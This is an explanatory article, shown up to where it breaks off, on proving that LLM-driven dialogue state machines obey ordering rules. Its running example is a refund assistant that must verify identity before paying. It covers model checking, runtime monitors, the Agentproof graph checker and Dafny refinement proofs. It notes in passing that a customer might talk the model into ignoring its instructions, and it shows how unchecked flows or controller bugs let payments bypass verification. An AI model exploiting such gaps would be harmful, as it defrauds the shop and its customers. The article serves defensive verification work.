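# Formal verification of dialogue state machines that contain language models

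## What does it mean to verify a dialogue state machine?

A dialogue state machine is a program that divides a conversation into a fixed set of states, such as "asking who the customer is" or "paying the refund", and determines which states can follow each one. Companies build chatbots and voice assistants this way when a conversation can lead to an action that matters, such as a payment. In many current systems, a language model inside the machine interprets the user's messages, chooses among the permitted next steps and writes the replies. Its output can differ between runs on the same input.

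Verifying a dialogue state machine means proving mathematically that it obeys a stated rule. Testing gives weaker assurance because it covers only the conversations somebody thought to try, while a proof covers every conversation the system can have. The proof is about a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the system's states and the transitions between them. In model checking, one of the main techniques, a program searches the entire formal model for a path that breaks the rule and, if it finds one, returns it as a counterexample. The textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (2008) traces the method to the early 1980s, when Clarke and Emerson, and independently Queille and Sifakis, developed it. Engineers have since used it on communication protocols, computer hardware and spacecraft software. One limit that the textbook describes, and that matters for chatbots, is that a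 model checker verifies the formal model and not the actual product, so its result is only as good as the formal model.

### The controller and the language model

Developers were building chatbots as state machines well before large language models. In an intent-based chatbot, a trained classifier assigns each message to one of a fixed list of intents, or things a user may want, and extracts details such as an amount or a date. The message "I need a taxi to the station" becomes an intent to book a taxi, with "station" as the destination. Logic written by a developer then selects the next step, and the chatbot sends a reply the developer also wrote. Two well-known platforms are Google's Dialogflow and Rasa, an open-source framework. Google Cloud's *Flow-based agent basics* describes a Dialogflow conversation as a state machine whose states are "pages". A "route" leads from one page to another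 when the message matches an intent, a condition on the stored data holds, or both are true. *Towards the Assessment of Task-based Chatbots* (Masserini, Clerissi and colleagues, 2025) counted 5,271 distinct Rasa chatbots on GitHub in January 2025. The Rasa framework is now in maintenance mode, and the company, also called Rasa, directs developers to a successor built around language models.

The fixed list of intents was the weak point. A bank customer who writes "I lost my wallet" may want to block a card or to replace it, and the classifier has to choose one intent without regard to the rest of the conversation. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes the design that Rasa adopted instead. The language model reads the whole transcript together with descriptions of the available tasks, and outputs a few commands from a small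 vocabulary, such as starting a task, filling in a value, cancelling, or handing over to a human. If the assistant asks whether a traveller is flying economy and the traveller answers "sadly", the language model outputs a command that sets the economy-class field to true. The controller, an ordinary program that stores the current state and carries out transitions, then validates the commands, updates its records and runs the steps of the task until it needs another message from the user. The language model has no command for deleting or rewriting those steps. Replies come from templates. A developer can have the language model rephrase them, but the new wording may change the meaning.

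Other systems divide the work between code and the language model differently. *SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework in which either a fixed rule or a language model picks the next transition from those that the state machine offers. If only one transition is available, the program takes it automatically. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) leaves much less to the language model. Its customer-support controller uses rules to interpret messages, sends a fixed reply whenever the state determines what to send, and calls the language model only for messages that no rule can interpret, such as a question about where to find a setting. Interpreting the message, choosing the transition and writing the reply are thus separate tasks, and a developer can assign each to code or to the language model. Interpretation is the hardest to do without a language model. Google Cloud warns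 that even in the flows it markets as deterministic, the step of understanding what the user wants may not be completely deterministic.

A developer can also do without a fixed flow, meaning a set list of conversation states and permitted transitions. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which language models and tools follow predefined code paths, from agents, in which the language model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic considers customer support a natural fit for agents and mentions issuing refunds as an example. A developer can write in the prompt that the agent must verify a customer before sharing order details, but, as Shrivastava (2026) points out in *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals*, nobody can guarantee that the agent will follow that sequence every time. A fixed flow defines in advance which steps are possible, and a developer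 can base a proof on that definition.

### The refund assistant

Suppose that an online shop runs an assistant that pays refunds. Its flow has seven states.

| State | What happens there | Permitted next states |
|---|---|---|
| Greet | The assistant opens the conversation | Identify |
| Identify | The customer tries to show that the account is theirs | Identify, Verified, Human |
| Verified | The controller records "identity verified" | Decide |
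| Decide | The assistant discusses the claim and looks up the order | Decide, Pay, Human |
| Pay | The controller calls the payment service | End |
| Human | A member of staff takes over | End |
| End | The conversation is over | none |

The main rule is that the conversation never enters Pay before it has entered Verified. Such rules are common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule, that authentication must precede data access, as its example of an ordering constraint that a fluent plan from a language model may violate.

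In the Decide state, a customer writes that a blender arrived with a cracked jug. The controller sends the language model the transcript, the name of the current state and the three branches open from it: repeat, pay or hand over. The language model returns "repeat" and a question about when the parcel came. The controller confirms that this branch is on the list, keeps the conversation in Decide and sends the customer the question. If the language model had returned a branch not on the list, the controller would have discarded it.

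For some transitions, the controller also checks a guard, a condition that must hold before it makes the transition. The guard on the transition from Identify to Verified has two possible versions, and the shop's choice between them matters a lot.

In design A, the controller sends a one-time passcode to the phone number on the account. A few lines of code extract the digits from the customer's next message and compare them with the digits sent. The language model may word the request for the passcode and choose between asking again and handing over to a human, but the comparison uses none of its output.

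In design B, the language model asks questions about the account, such as what the customer last ordered and where it was delivered. It then judges whether the answers prove identity and returns yes or no. If it returns yes, the controller moves to Verified.

Both versions have counterparts in existing software. Chen and colleagues define a guard in SHERPA as either a logical expression over stored data or the name of an action, which may be a call to another language model. Salesforce's Agentforce lets developers hide an action from the language model until a stored variable becomes true, and Salesforce advises them never to let the language model set that variable. Rasa's *Thinking CALMly* likewise tells developers to restrict access with a coded condition rather than a description that the language model has to interpret. Design B goes against this advice, but a shop might still choose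 it because it works for a customer who has lost the phone.

In both designs, the controller records "identity verified". This entry is part of the recorded state, which is what the controller has stored about the conversation, whether or not it is true. The entry means that somebody typed the right digits in design A, and that the language model accepted some answers as convincing in design B.

### The assistant as a transition system

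The usual formal model for such a system is a transition system, which *Principles of Model Checking* defines as a tuple (S, Act, →, I, AP, L). For the refund assistant, S is the set of seven states, and I, the set of initial states, contains only Greet. The transition relation → lists every permitted move. Act is a set of names for the actions that accompany the moves, which the textbook omits where they are irrelevant, as they are here. AP is a set of atomic propositions, statements that are true or false in a given state, and the labelling function L assigns to each state the propositions that are true in it. The refund assistant needs three propositions, *verified*, *pay* and *end*. Each is true only in the state it is named after, so L(Pay) = {*pay*} and L(Greet) is the empty set.

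An execution is a path through the system from an initial state, for example Greet, Identify, Identify, Verified, Decide, Pay, End. When several transitions leave a state, the choice among them is nondeterministic, meaning the formal model doesn't specify which one will occur or how likely each is. The textbook lists an unpredictable human user among the things nondeterminism can represent.

The transition → is a relation rather than a function because, when a language model samples its output, the same state and the same text can lead to different next states. *CLARITY* (2025), which describes a clinical assistant for routing and triage, instead defines its state machine with a transition function, so the current state, the user's message and the chat history determine exactly one next state. This is accurate as long as every component returns the same output for the same input.

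The formal model omits much of the detail. A customer in Identify can type any string, but the model includes only the three things that can happen next. It also omits the guards, so Designs A and B, which have the same states and arrows, are identical as transition systems.

A state is reachable if some execution leads to it. Pay is reachable from Greet, as it should be, in four moves through Identify, Verified and Decide. Checking the main rule also means testing reachability, by looking for a path from Greet to Pay that does not pass through Verified. When probabilities are available, one can also ask how likely a conversation is to reach a given state.

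### Safety, liveness and a first formula

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set. A conversation that stops is represented as an infinite sequence that repeats its last state, so the formal model has an arrow from End to itself.

A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens. In Alpern and Schneider's definition, every execution that breaks the rule does so at an identifiable point, and no continuation can undo the violation. In symbols, let σᵢ be the first i states of an execution σ. If σ is not in the property P, then for some i, σᵢβ is outside P for every continuation β. The main rule is a safety property because a conversation that began Greet, Identify, Pay would break it whatever came afterwards.

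A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens, for instance that the conversation reaches End. No finite sequence of turns can violate it, because every finite sequence α has some continuation β that puts αβ in P. A customer who has failed to prove their identity fifty times may still reach a human on the next attempt. Only a conversation that never ends breaks the rule, which in this flow means one that repeats Identify or Decide forever. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. "The conversation reaches End within forty turns" is a safety property because any violation is certain by the fortieth turn. Developers often prefer such bounded rules, and *CLARITY* limits the number of attempts in its internal loop.

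A specification usually needs both safety and liveness properties. The newsletter Computer Things observes that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. For example, a refund assistant that never left the Greet state would follow the main rule but never issue a refund.

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order of events over time. In linear temporal logic, or LTL, a formula is true or false of a single execution, and a system satisfies the formula if all its executions do. The main rule becomes:

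¬*pay* W *verified*

This formula is read "not pay, weak until verified". The sign ¬ means "not", and *pay* is true only when the conversation is in the state Pay, so ¬*pay* is true in every other state. Likewise, *verified* is true when the conversation is in the state Verified. The operator W, "weak until", requires the condition on its left to hold in every state before the first one in which the condition on its right holds. If the right-hand condition never holds, the left-hand condition must hold forever.

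Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, catalogued recurring forms of rule like this one so that developers would not have to invent formulas from scratch. The web page *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* gives ¬P W S as the translation of "S precedes P". It also defines weak until by way of simpler operators:

p W q = □p ∨ (p U q)

Here □ means "always", ∨ means "or", and U is the ordinary "until", which requires its right-hand condition to become true at some point. Ordinary until would be wrong for the refund assistant because a conversation in which the customer cannot prove their identity and goes to a member of staff would violate ¬*pay* U *verified*, even though no money has been paid. Alpern and Schneider use until as their example of a property with both a safety part and a liveness part, and weak until keeps only the safety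 part. The separate requirement that the conversation finish is written ◇*end*, where ◇ means "eventually".

The labels need as much care as the operators. In the textbook's example, a vending machine delivers a drink only after the customer has paid, and the states that deliver a drink are labelled both *paid* and *drink*. With those labels, ¬*drink* W *paid* would be true even of a machine that jumped straight to delivery, because *paid* becomes true in the same state as *drink*. In the refund assistant, only the state Verified is labelled *verified*, so a jump straight to Pay violates the assistant's formula.

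The formula also doesn't cover the text of the replies. If the assistant wrote "your refund is on its way" while still in Identify, it would mislead the customer without breaking the rule.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Customers are one source of uncertainty. They phrase the same request in many ways, change their minds, and sometimes lie. An impostor can adapt to the assistant's questions and try again later with better answers, so what they type may not follow a stable probability distribution.

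Sampling in the language model is another. A language model, as Chen and colleagues summarise it, estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The software commonly draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same answers in design B can therefore produce a yes on one run and a no on the next. Developers can remove this randomness, for example by always taking the most probable token. *CLARITY* uses deterministic decoding of this general sort on safety-critical paths and allows limited sampling in open dialogue. Deterministic decoding makes the output repeatable, which helps with testing, but a language model that misreads a sentence will then misread it every time.

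Outside tools add uncertainty. The passcode may never arrive, the order database may be out of date, and the payment service may refuse the transfer. Dialogflow has a built-in event for errors in calls to outside services. Bocklisch and colleagues' example of a money-transfer task has a branch for a failed transfer, in which the assistant reports the failure and the task ends. The refund assistant also goes from Pay to End whether or not the money went through. Being in Pay therefore means that the controller has called the payment service, but the customer may not have been refunded.

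These sources call for different assumptions. Sampling follows definite probabilities once the input is fixed, and engineers can estimate a tool's failure rate from its logs. To be cautious, they can assume that a determined fraudster might type any possible input.

### Kinds of guarantee

The strongest claim about the refund assistant is that it never enters Pay before Verified, whatever the language model outputs. This worst-case guarantee covers every path in the formal model, however improbable, so a single counterexample refutes it. Proving it does not require knowing how often the language model makes mistakes.

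A probabilistic guarantee is the claim that a violation occurs with probability at most p, say in no more than one conversation in ten thousand. This kind of guarantee is useful for Design B because nobody can rule out that the language model will sometimes accept an impostor's answers, but it makes sense to ask how often. The calculation replaces nondeterministic choices with probabilities, for instance in a Markov chain, where the next state depends only on the current state and chance. Errors in those probabilities make the result less accurate. The event to bound is a payment to someone who does not own the account. Bounding violations of ¬*pay* W *verified* would not be enough, because the formula still holds when an impostor gets through, since the controller passed through Verified before paying.

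The remaining claim is that any violation will be detected or stopped while the conversation runs. This is the task of a monitor, a program that reads events as they happen and reports whether a rule is kept, broken or still undecided. *RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) presents monitoring of this kind for Rasa and Dialogflow chatbots. A monitor that reads the shop's payment log can report an unverified refund only after the money has gone. Preventing the refund requires a check before the controller calls the payment service.

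## What can be proved if the language model may choose any branch?

Nobody can predict every branch that a language model will choose, so the formal model represents each of the language model's decisions as a free choice among all the permitted transitions, with no probabilities attached. In the refund assistant's Decide state, for example, the formal model allows repeating, paying and handing over to a human on every visit, whatever the customer has written. A model checker then examines every path that these choices can produce.

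The result applies to the actual assistant because the controller discards any branch that is not on its list, so every real conversation follows a path in the formal model. Let R be the set of real conversations, F the set of paths in the formal model and P the set of sequences that obey the rule. The controller ensures that R ⊆ F and the model checker establishes that F ⊆ P, so R ⊆ P. This holds for any language model, prompt or temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). It also holds if a customer persuades the language model to ignore its instructions, because the controller still accepts only permitted branches.

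The inclusion holds in only one direction. A path to Pay in the formal model shows that the flow permits a payment, but not that any language model would ever follow that path.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) instead presents a tool that queries one particular language model for its choice in each state it can reach, and checks only the resulting behaviour. This can prove more because it excludes choices that this language model never makes, but the proof no longer holds if somebody changes the language model or the prompt. The tool also assumes that each choice depends only on the current state, whereas the refund assistant's language model receives the whole transcript as input.

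A free-choice proof still needs a correct formal model that includes every route to the payment service. If the language model could call the payment service directly while the conversation was in Identify, a proof about the seven states would not cover that call. The proof also assumes that the running controller follows the flow, which somebody has to establish separately. It cannot show whether the language model in design B judges identity correctly.

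### Searching for an unverified payment

For the original flow, one can check the main rule, no Pay before Verified, by deleting Verified and seeing which states are still reachable from Greet. Only Identify, Human and End are still reachable. Pay is unreachable because only Decide leads to it, and the only way into Decide from another state is through Verified. Every path from Greet to Pay therefore passes through Verified, which proves the rule.

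Now suppose the shop adds an eighth state, "Resume case", for customers who come back about a claim they have already opened. Greet can lead to Resume case, where the assistant looks up the claim, and Resume case leads to Decide. The developer assumed that anyone with an open claim had proved their identity when they opened it, but nothing in the flow enforces that.

Breadth-first search finds the mistake. It explores states in order of their distance from the start and notes, for each new state, which state it came from. One move from Greet leads to Identify or Resume case. Two moves lead to Verified, Human or Decide, and three moves lead to End or Pay. Following the notes back from Pay gives the counterexample:

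Greet → Resume case → Decide → Pay

A customer could take this path by asking about an existing claim and describing a broken blender. The language model would only have to choose "pay" at the first opportunity.

The search found the fault only because the shortest path to Pay happens to be the faulty one. Suppose that Resume case led to Decide through two further states, one to fetch the claim and one to summarise it. The search would then reach Decide through Verified first, mark it as explored, and ignore it when reaching it again from the summary state. It would report a path to Pay that passes through Verified and miss the one that doesn't. The search therefore has to keep track of whether verification has happened.

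### Combining the flow with the rule

An automaton with three states can do this. The states are N (not verified), V (verified) and X (violated). The automaton starts in N and reads the label of each state that the conversation enters. In N, the label *verified* moves it to V, the label *pay* moves it to X, and any other label leaves it in N. It never leaves V, because a conversation that has passed through Verified can no longer break the rule, and it never leaves X, because a violation is permanent.

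The search now runs over pairs of a conversation state and an automaton state. Eight conversation states and three automaton states give at most 24 pairs. The search finds the violation in the faulty flow after nine pairs.

| Moves from Greet | New pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | (Greet, N) |
| 1 | (Identify, N), (Resume case, N) |
| 2 | (Verified, V), (Human, N), (Decide, N) |
| 3 | (Decide, V), (End, N), (Pay, X) |

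Decide appears twice, once with N and once with V, and the search follows both. A longer detour from Resume case would no longer make the search miss the fault, because the search would not yet have visited (Decide, N) when it got there.

If the shop redirects Resume case to Identify, the search finds ten reachable pairs and then has nothing left to explore. None of the pairs contains X, so the rule is proved for the repaired flow. Identify and Decide can repeat without limit, so there are infinitely many possible conversations, but the finite search covers them all because they move only among these ten pairs.

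### Where the formal model comes from

Researchers checked dialogue designs this way before language models took over interpretation. Radomski (2015), in *Formal Verification of Multimodal Dialogs in Pervasive Environments*, developed a way to automatically translate state charts, a notation for nested state machines, into the input language of a model checker. He applied it to the user interface of a commercial consumer product. Hwerbi (2020), in *Ontology-Based Chatbot for Disaster Management*, checked the state machine of a COVID-19 information chatbot in UPPAAL, a model checker that can also represent time.

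*A Modeling Strategy for the Verification of Context-Oriented Chatbot Conversational Flows* (Silva, Rodrigues and Canedo, 2023) provides templates for describing a chatbot's flow in UPPAAL, so that a designer can check it before anyone writes the program. Gatti and colleagues describe the test case as a hotel-booking chatbot. The evaluation consisted of feedback from a few chatbot developers with different levels of expertise, who found the strategy useful for prototyping conversations and refining requirements. This is some evidence that developers can use the method, but it doesn't measure how many faults the method finds or whether the finished chatbots have fewer.

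A hand-written formal model can become wrong as soon as somebody edits the program. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts the flow from the program itself. It supports four frameworks for building applications around language models: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. A LangGraph program lists its steps and arrows explicitly, so the extraction is fairly direct. A CrewAI program supplies a list of tasks, and the arrows depend on a setting that determines how the tasks run. In AutoGen the arrows depend on the order in which agents take turns, and in Google ADK they depend on how the developer has nested the agents. The tool converts programs from all four frameworks into one kind of graph, whose nodes have types such as "tool", "language model", "router" and "human".

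This saves some work. For an email-sorting workflow with eight nodes, Xavier and colleagues estimate that an equivalent description for SPIN, a general-purpose model checker, takes about 60 lines of hand-written code.

If the extracted graph omits an arrow that the program has, the search may miss a violation and the proof is worthless. An extra arrow is less serious because the worst it can cause is a false alarm. In 27 test cases, the extractors recovered every node and arrow correctly, but these were short stand-in programs rather than real applications. The extractors also got some node types wrong. In LangGraph, Agentproof recognises a human step by looking for "human" in its name, so it would classify a step called "manager_approval" as a call to a language model.

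Some frameworks also let a program add agents or arrows while it is running. The earlier result does not cover the changed graph, so somebody has to extract and check the graph again. Dependence on a fixed graph is common in this field. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 verify before execution, and most of those need a finite workflow specified in advance.

### Rules about what must follow

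Agentproof checks rules about the order of events by the same pairing of graph and automaton. It offers seven forms of rule:

- an event never occurs
- *a* is followed by *b*
- *a* holds until *b*
- *b* comes within *k* steps of *a*
- *a* is followed by *b*, and *b* by *c*
- two rules both hold
- at least one of two rules holds

None of these directly expresses the refund assistant's main rule. The "until" form comes closest, but its left side must be the name of an event, so it can't be the negation "not pay". Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that the language has no operators that refer to the past. Those operators would allow a rule such as "if the assistant pays, it has verified earlier".

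The gap affects one of their own examples. They write the requirement that a software deployment needs approval as "deploy is followed by approve", which puts the approval after the deployment, too late to prevent it.

The "followed by" form is also weaker than its name suggests. Its automaton has three states: idle, waiting and violated. The event *a* moves it from idle to waiting, and *b* moves it back to idle. It enters the violated state only if *a* occurs again while it is waiting. The automaton therefore checks only that *a* does not recur before *b*. If a conversation ends while the automaton is waiting, it reports no violation, even though *b* has not followed *a*.

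Suppose the shop wants a written confirmation after every payment. The seven-state flow has no confirmation step, since Pay leads straight to End. But it allows only one payment per conversation, so the automaton can never reach the violated state, and the flow passes. A single deployment that nobody approves would pass for the same reason.

This behaviour makes sense in a monitor that watches a live conversation, because the confirmation may still come while the conversation continues, and reporting a violation would be wrong. When checking the graph, however, the developer can use the fact that End is final. If the developer adds a transition from waiting to violated that the automaton takes when the conversation enters End, the search returns the path through Verified, Decide and Pay to End as a counterexample.

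### What the checks have found

Agentproof also runs six checks on the graph's structure that don't require a rule about events. It checks for unreachable exits, reachable nodes with no path to an exit, and dead ends. It also checks for routers with unconditional arrows, tool nodes that name no tool, and workflows with no human step.

By default, the check for a human step tests only whether such a step exists somewhere in the graph. The faulty refund flow would pass because it contains the state Human, even though a customer can reach Pay through Resume case without any human step. A stricter optional version deletes all the human steps and searches for a path to a sensitive tool. The proof of the main rule above used the same method, deleting Verified instead.

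Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had a structural defect. In one, an email assistant drafted a reply but had no arrow to the step that sends it. In another, a group of brainstorming agents passed the turn around forever. Ten workflows lacked a human step that the tests required, although the researchers consider some of these reports debatable because the tasks carried little risk.

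The authors wrote the 18 workflows themselves and deliberately included known mistakes, so the figures show that the tool can find defects of those kinds, not how common defects are in software in use. All 15 rules they wrote for the evaluation fit the seven forms, but the same team had designed the forms. The most useful comparison is with random testing. The search of the whole graph found one rule violation that ten random runs of each workflow missed, an email draft without the required review.

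Speed is unlikely to be a problem. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes. That figure excludes the search over pairs, but this search never explored more than 24 pairs in any of the 18 workflows.

In *A model-based solution for automated (Re-)engineering of task-oriented chatbots*, Pérez-Soler, Guerra and de Lara (2026) examined 291 open-source chatbots that other people had written for Dialogflow and Rasa, mostly from GitHub. Their tool, Conga, found at least one issue in 93.8% of them. Only three of the 3,021 issues were errors, all in the same chatbot, which contained text in languages it did not declare. The rest were warnings, for example that an intent had fewer than three example phrases, or that the chatbot had no reply for messages it could not classify.

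Conga's rules mostly concern whether the parts of a chatbot's description are complete and consistent, but a few apply to the conversation flow. One requires a request before every response from an outside service, and no chatbot broke it. Another warns about loops with no branch leading out, and Conga found such loops in 4 of the 16 Dialogflow chatbots with loops. No built-in rule covers an order such as verification before payment. Neither this study nor the Agentproof evaluation shows how often chatbots in use contain a path like the one through Resume case.

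*AgentVerify* (2026) explicitly treats the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle" inside a finite state machine, meaning that the model may choose any branch. In its experiments, however, the tool checked only the paths that an agent had taken. The agent, based on GPT-4-turbo, ran through 15 synthetic scenarios, and the tool checked the recording of each run. The reported accuracy was 86.67%, compared with 80% for simple conditions that a program checked before and after each action. The difference is one scenario and is not statistically significant. AgentVerify's live monitor scored 6.67%.

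Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias. The study is weak evidence about the tool and has little bearing on whether free choice is a sound method. The method's soundness depends on the inclusion R ⊆ F, which is a matter of logic and of how the controller works.

### False alarms and stored data

Letting the language model choose any branch includes paths that no real conversation can follow. Suppose the shop instead repairs Resume case by keeping the arrow to Decide and adding a coded guard. The controller takes this arrow only if it has recorded "identity verified" in the current conversation, and otherwise goes to Identify. The shop also adds an arrow from Decide back to Resume case so that a verified customer can switch to another claim.

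At the start of a conversation the record is empty, and the guard blocks the path from Greet through Resume case to Decide. But the graph doesn't contain the guard, so the search returns the same counterexample as before. Agentproof would too, because it treats every conditional arrow as one a conversation can take. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often such false alarms occur.

The false counterexample disappears if the formal model includes the stored value. Each of the eight states splits into two versions, one with "identity verified" on record and one without, and the guard removes the arrow from the version without it. The model then has up to 16 states, or up to 48 pairs when combined with the rule's automaton.

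Each additional yes-or-no field doubles the number of possible states, so ten such fields give up to 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192. If the controller also stores a refund amount of up to €500 in whole cents, the 50,001 possible amounts raise the maximum to about 410 million. Many of these combinations may be unreachable, but large state counts are still a practical concern. *Formal Analysis of the Contract Automata Runtime Environment with Uppaal* (2025) describes exhaustive checks that generated hundreds of millions of states even with the parameters kept small.

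Developers can often avoid this by recording less detail. If the only guard on the amount checks whether it exceeds €100, the formal model needs just two values, "above the limit" and "not above the limit", and the total falls from 410 million to 16,384. The simplification is safe as long as it keeps every path that the exact amounts would allow. The formal model can leave out the transcript entirely, because free choice already allows for anything the language model might do after reading it. Including the transcript would make the formal model infinite, since a transcript has no fixed maximum length.

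Adding rules also increases the computation needed. Two rules with three-state automata produce a combined automaton with up to nine states. The developer can instead check each rule in a separate search, because a flow obeys both rules exactly when it obeys each of them.

### Will the conversation end?

Free choice is much less useful for proving liveness. The refund flow fails the rule ◇*end* because the language model may choose "repeat" on every visit to Identify or Decide.

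Reachability and liveness are easy to confuse here, but UPPAAL has a separate query for each. *UPPAAi* (2026), which describes a way of connecting UPPAAL to language models, lists E<> for reachability and A<> for liveness. The query "E<> end" is true if some path reaches End, and "A<> end" is true if every path does. For the refund assistant, the first is true and the second is false. Agentproof's check that every reachable node has a path to an exit is closer to the first query. Decide would pass this check because it has a path to an exit, even if the language model never takes it.

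One response is to assume fairness. Under weak fairness, a conversation eventually takes any branch that stays open. This rules out a conversation that remains in Decide forever, because the branch to Human would be open the whole time. It rules out remaining in Identify forever for the same reason, so the original flow satisfies ◇*end*. If the shop adds the arrow from Decide back to Resume case, weak fairness is not enough, because a conversation could alternate between the two states forever, and the branch to Human would be open only in Decide. Strong fairness rules this out because it requires a conversation to eventually take any branch that is open infinitely often.

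Fairness is an assumption about the language model and the customer, so the result no longer covers every language model. The assumption would be reasonable if the language model had some fixed minimum chance above zero of leaving Decide on each visit. But a language model that asks another question whenever a claim is unclear might not have that chance if the customer never gives a clear answer. The shop can't confirm the assumption from its logs, because every finite conversation is consistent with it. The assumption also sets no limit on length, so a fair conversation could take a million turns to end.

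The alternative is a turn limit. Suppose the controller counts visits and removes the option to repeat after the fifth visit to Identify and the tenth visit to Decide. The longest possible conversation in the original flow is then Greet, five visits to Identify, Verified, ten visits to Decide, Pay and End, or 19 states counting repeats. This bound holds for every language model. It is a safety property, so the ordinary search can prove it, and the counters increase the formal model from 7 states to only 20.

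Conga's code generator introduces a similar limit for a different reason. The version of Rasa it supports has no conversation loops, so the generator imitates a loop by writing out five repetitions.

The turn limit is the better choice for the refund assistant because a few lines of code replace an assumption that nobody can check. However, a customer who needs an eleventh turn to explain a complicated claim has to finish with a member of staff or accept whatever the language model decides on the tenth. The controller also needs a timer, because if the customer closes the browser while the assistant is waiting for an answer, the turn count stops rising and the conversation stays open. The formal model then needs a transition for when the timer runs out.

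Neither method can show that a customer with a valid claim will receive a refund, because under free choice the language model may send every verified customer to Human. Those conversations all end and none breaks the main rule, but the assistant never pays a refund.

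## Does the proof hold for the program that runs?

A proof about the flow protects the shop only if the controller follows the flow. A controller can deviate from it in many ways, most of which don't change the diagram.

### How a program leaves its flow

A tool call inside a step is one way the running program can do something the proof doesn't cover. In LangGraph, each step is an ordinary function that can call a language model or run other code, according to the framework's documentation, LangChain's *Graph API*. Suppose a developer adds a few lines to Identify that pay a €5 credit to customers who have waited too long. The shop would then pay customers before they had proved their identity, but Identify would still have the same three outgoing arrows, so Agentproof, the graph checker from Xavier and colleagues, would still pass the flow.

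A program can also take a transition that nobody declared. A LangGraph step can return a "Command", which updates the stored data and names the next step. LangChain's *How to combine control flow and state updates with Command* gives an example with three steps and no declared arrows between them. An annotation on the function lists the possible destinations, and LangGraph uses this list to draw the graph. If the annotation on Identify lists Verified and Human but the code can also return Decide, the drawing omits the arrow from Identify to Decide, which bypasses Verified.

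Shared data is another problem. Suppose a customer phones the shop to report a stolen handset, and the fraud team deletes "identity verified" from the record while the language model is composing a reply. The controller then saves the copy it read several seconds earlier, overwriting the fraud team's change. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced losses like this in Letta, a system that lets several agents share a block of memory. When four agents added to the same block at once, 18 of 24 additions disappeared without an error message.

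Khan also tested ToolNode, the LangGraph component that runs tool calls. It starts all the calls from one turn at the same time, so a fast tool can finish before a slow one that should come first. In 24 of 33 turns with several calls, the effects happened in the wrong order, and in some the test program sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet. The tools were simulated, so the rate means little. But in all 33 turns the transcript showed the results in the right order, so a developer who read only the transcript would have missed the fault.

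Error handling can skip a guard. If the service that sends passcodes times out, an error handler written to keep conversations moving might go on to the Decide state. Retrying a step can also repeat its actions. LangChain warns that a paused step restarts from its beginning when the conversation resumes, so any code before the pause runs a second time. A payment there could go out twice, although the flow allows only one.

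Developers can also change the flow while a conversation is paused. LangGraph lets them add steps and change arrows, and a resumed conversation combines its saved data with the new graph. Suppose an unverified customer reaches Decide through the faulty Resume case state and then leaves. While the conversation is paused, the shop redirects Resume case to Identify and proves the repaired flow correct. When the customer returns, the conversation resumes in Decide, one step from Pay. The proof doesn't cover this conversation because it assumes that every conversation starts at Greet in the repaired flow.

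The frameworks also have bugs of their own. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) classifies 409 fixed bugs from five frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. In 20 of them, the symptom was an unexpected sequence of steps, such as the wrong order or an early exit. Classified by cause, 17 bugs came from a missing check and 23 from wrong control flow. More than half of the 409 caused a crash or an error, which would annoy a customer but would not usually trigger a payment. The study shows that a correct flow can still fail because of a bug in the framework, but it does not measure how often that happens in use.

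### Matching every step

A refinement proof shows that a program does nothing its formal model forbids, although the program need not do everything the formal model permits. The proof starts by pairing each state of the program with a state of the formal model. Besides the name of the current step, the refund controller stores data such as the transcript, the passcode it sent and the number of attempts. The pairing ignores most of this data, so many program states correspond to the single formal state Identify.

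The proof then has to match every step of the program with a permitted step of the formal model. When the controller extracts the digits from a message, some of its variables change, but it is still paired with Identify, so the formal model stays there. When the digits match and the controller stores "identity verified", the matching step is the arrow from Identify to Verified. The timeout handler takes the program from Identify to Decide, but the flow has no such arrow. The proof fails there, so the developer can find the fault before it affects a customer.

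### The language model as a procedure with no body

Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to produce a refinement proof for a framework that runs language-model agents (*Containment Verification*, 2026). A Dafny programmer writes conditions alongside the code, such as what must be true before and after a procedure runs (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). Dafny translates the program and its conditions into logical statements and tries to prove them automatically.

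In Moon and Varshney's program, the language model is a procedure with declared inputs and a result type, Action, but no body. The verifier therefore has to allow for every possible value of type Action each time the program calls the procedure. The technical term for such an arbitrary value is "havoc". This is the same free choice that the model checker used for branches, applied here inside the code.

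The rule is a transition predicate, meaning a condition on a single step:

Π(c, a, e, c′)

Here c and c′ are the program's states before and after the step, a is the action that the language model returned, and e is the event that the program emits to the outside world. For the refund assistant, Π could be "if e is a payment, then c contains the entry *identity verified*". When the controller rejects an action, e is a special event with no effect. Only an actual payment can break the rule, so the language model can request one at any time without breaking it.

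The formal model has its own states m, events f and predicate Φ(m, a, f, m′). Write m ~ c when a state of the formal model is paired with a state of the program, and f ~ e for paired events. Moon and Varshney require three conditions:

- **Initial state:** m₀ ~ c₀.
- **Step simulation:** if m ~ c and the program can go from c to c′ on action a with event e, then the formal model can go from m to some m′ on the same action with some event f, where m′ ~ c′ and f ~ e.
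- **Safety preservation:** for every such pair of steps, if Φ(m, a, f, m′) is true then Π(c, a, e, c′) is true.

They also require that Φ hold at every step of the formal model, whatever the actions, and that both systems have some response to every action in every state.

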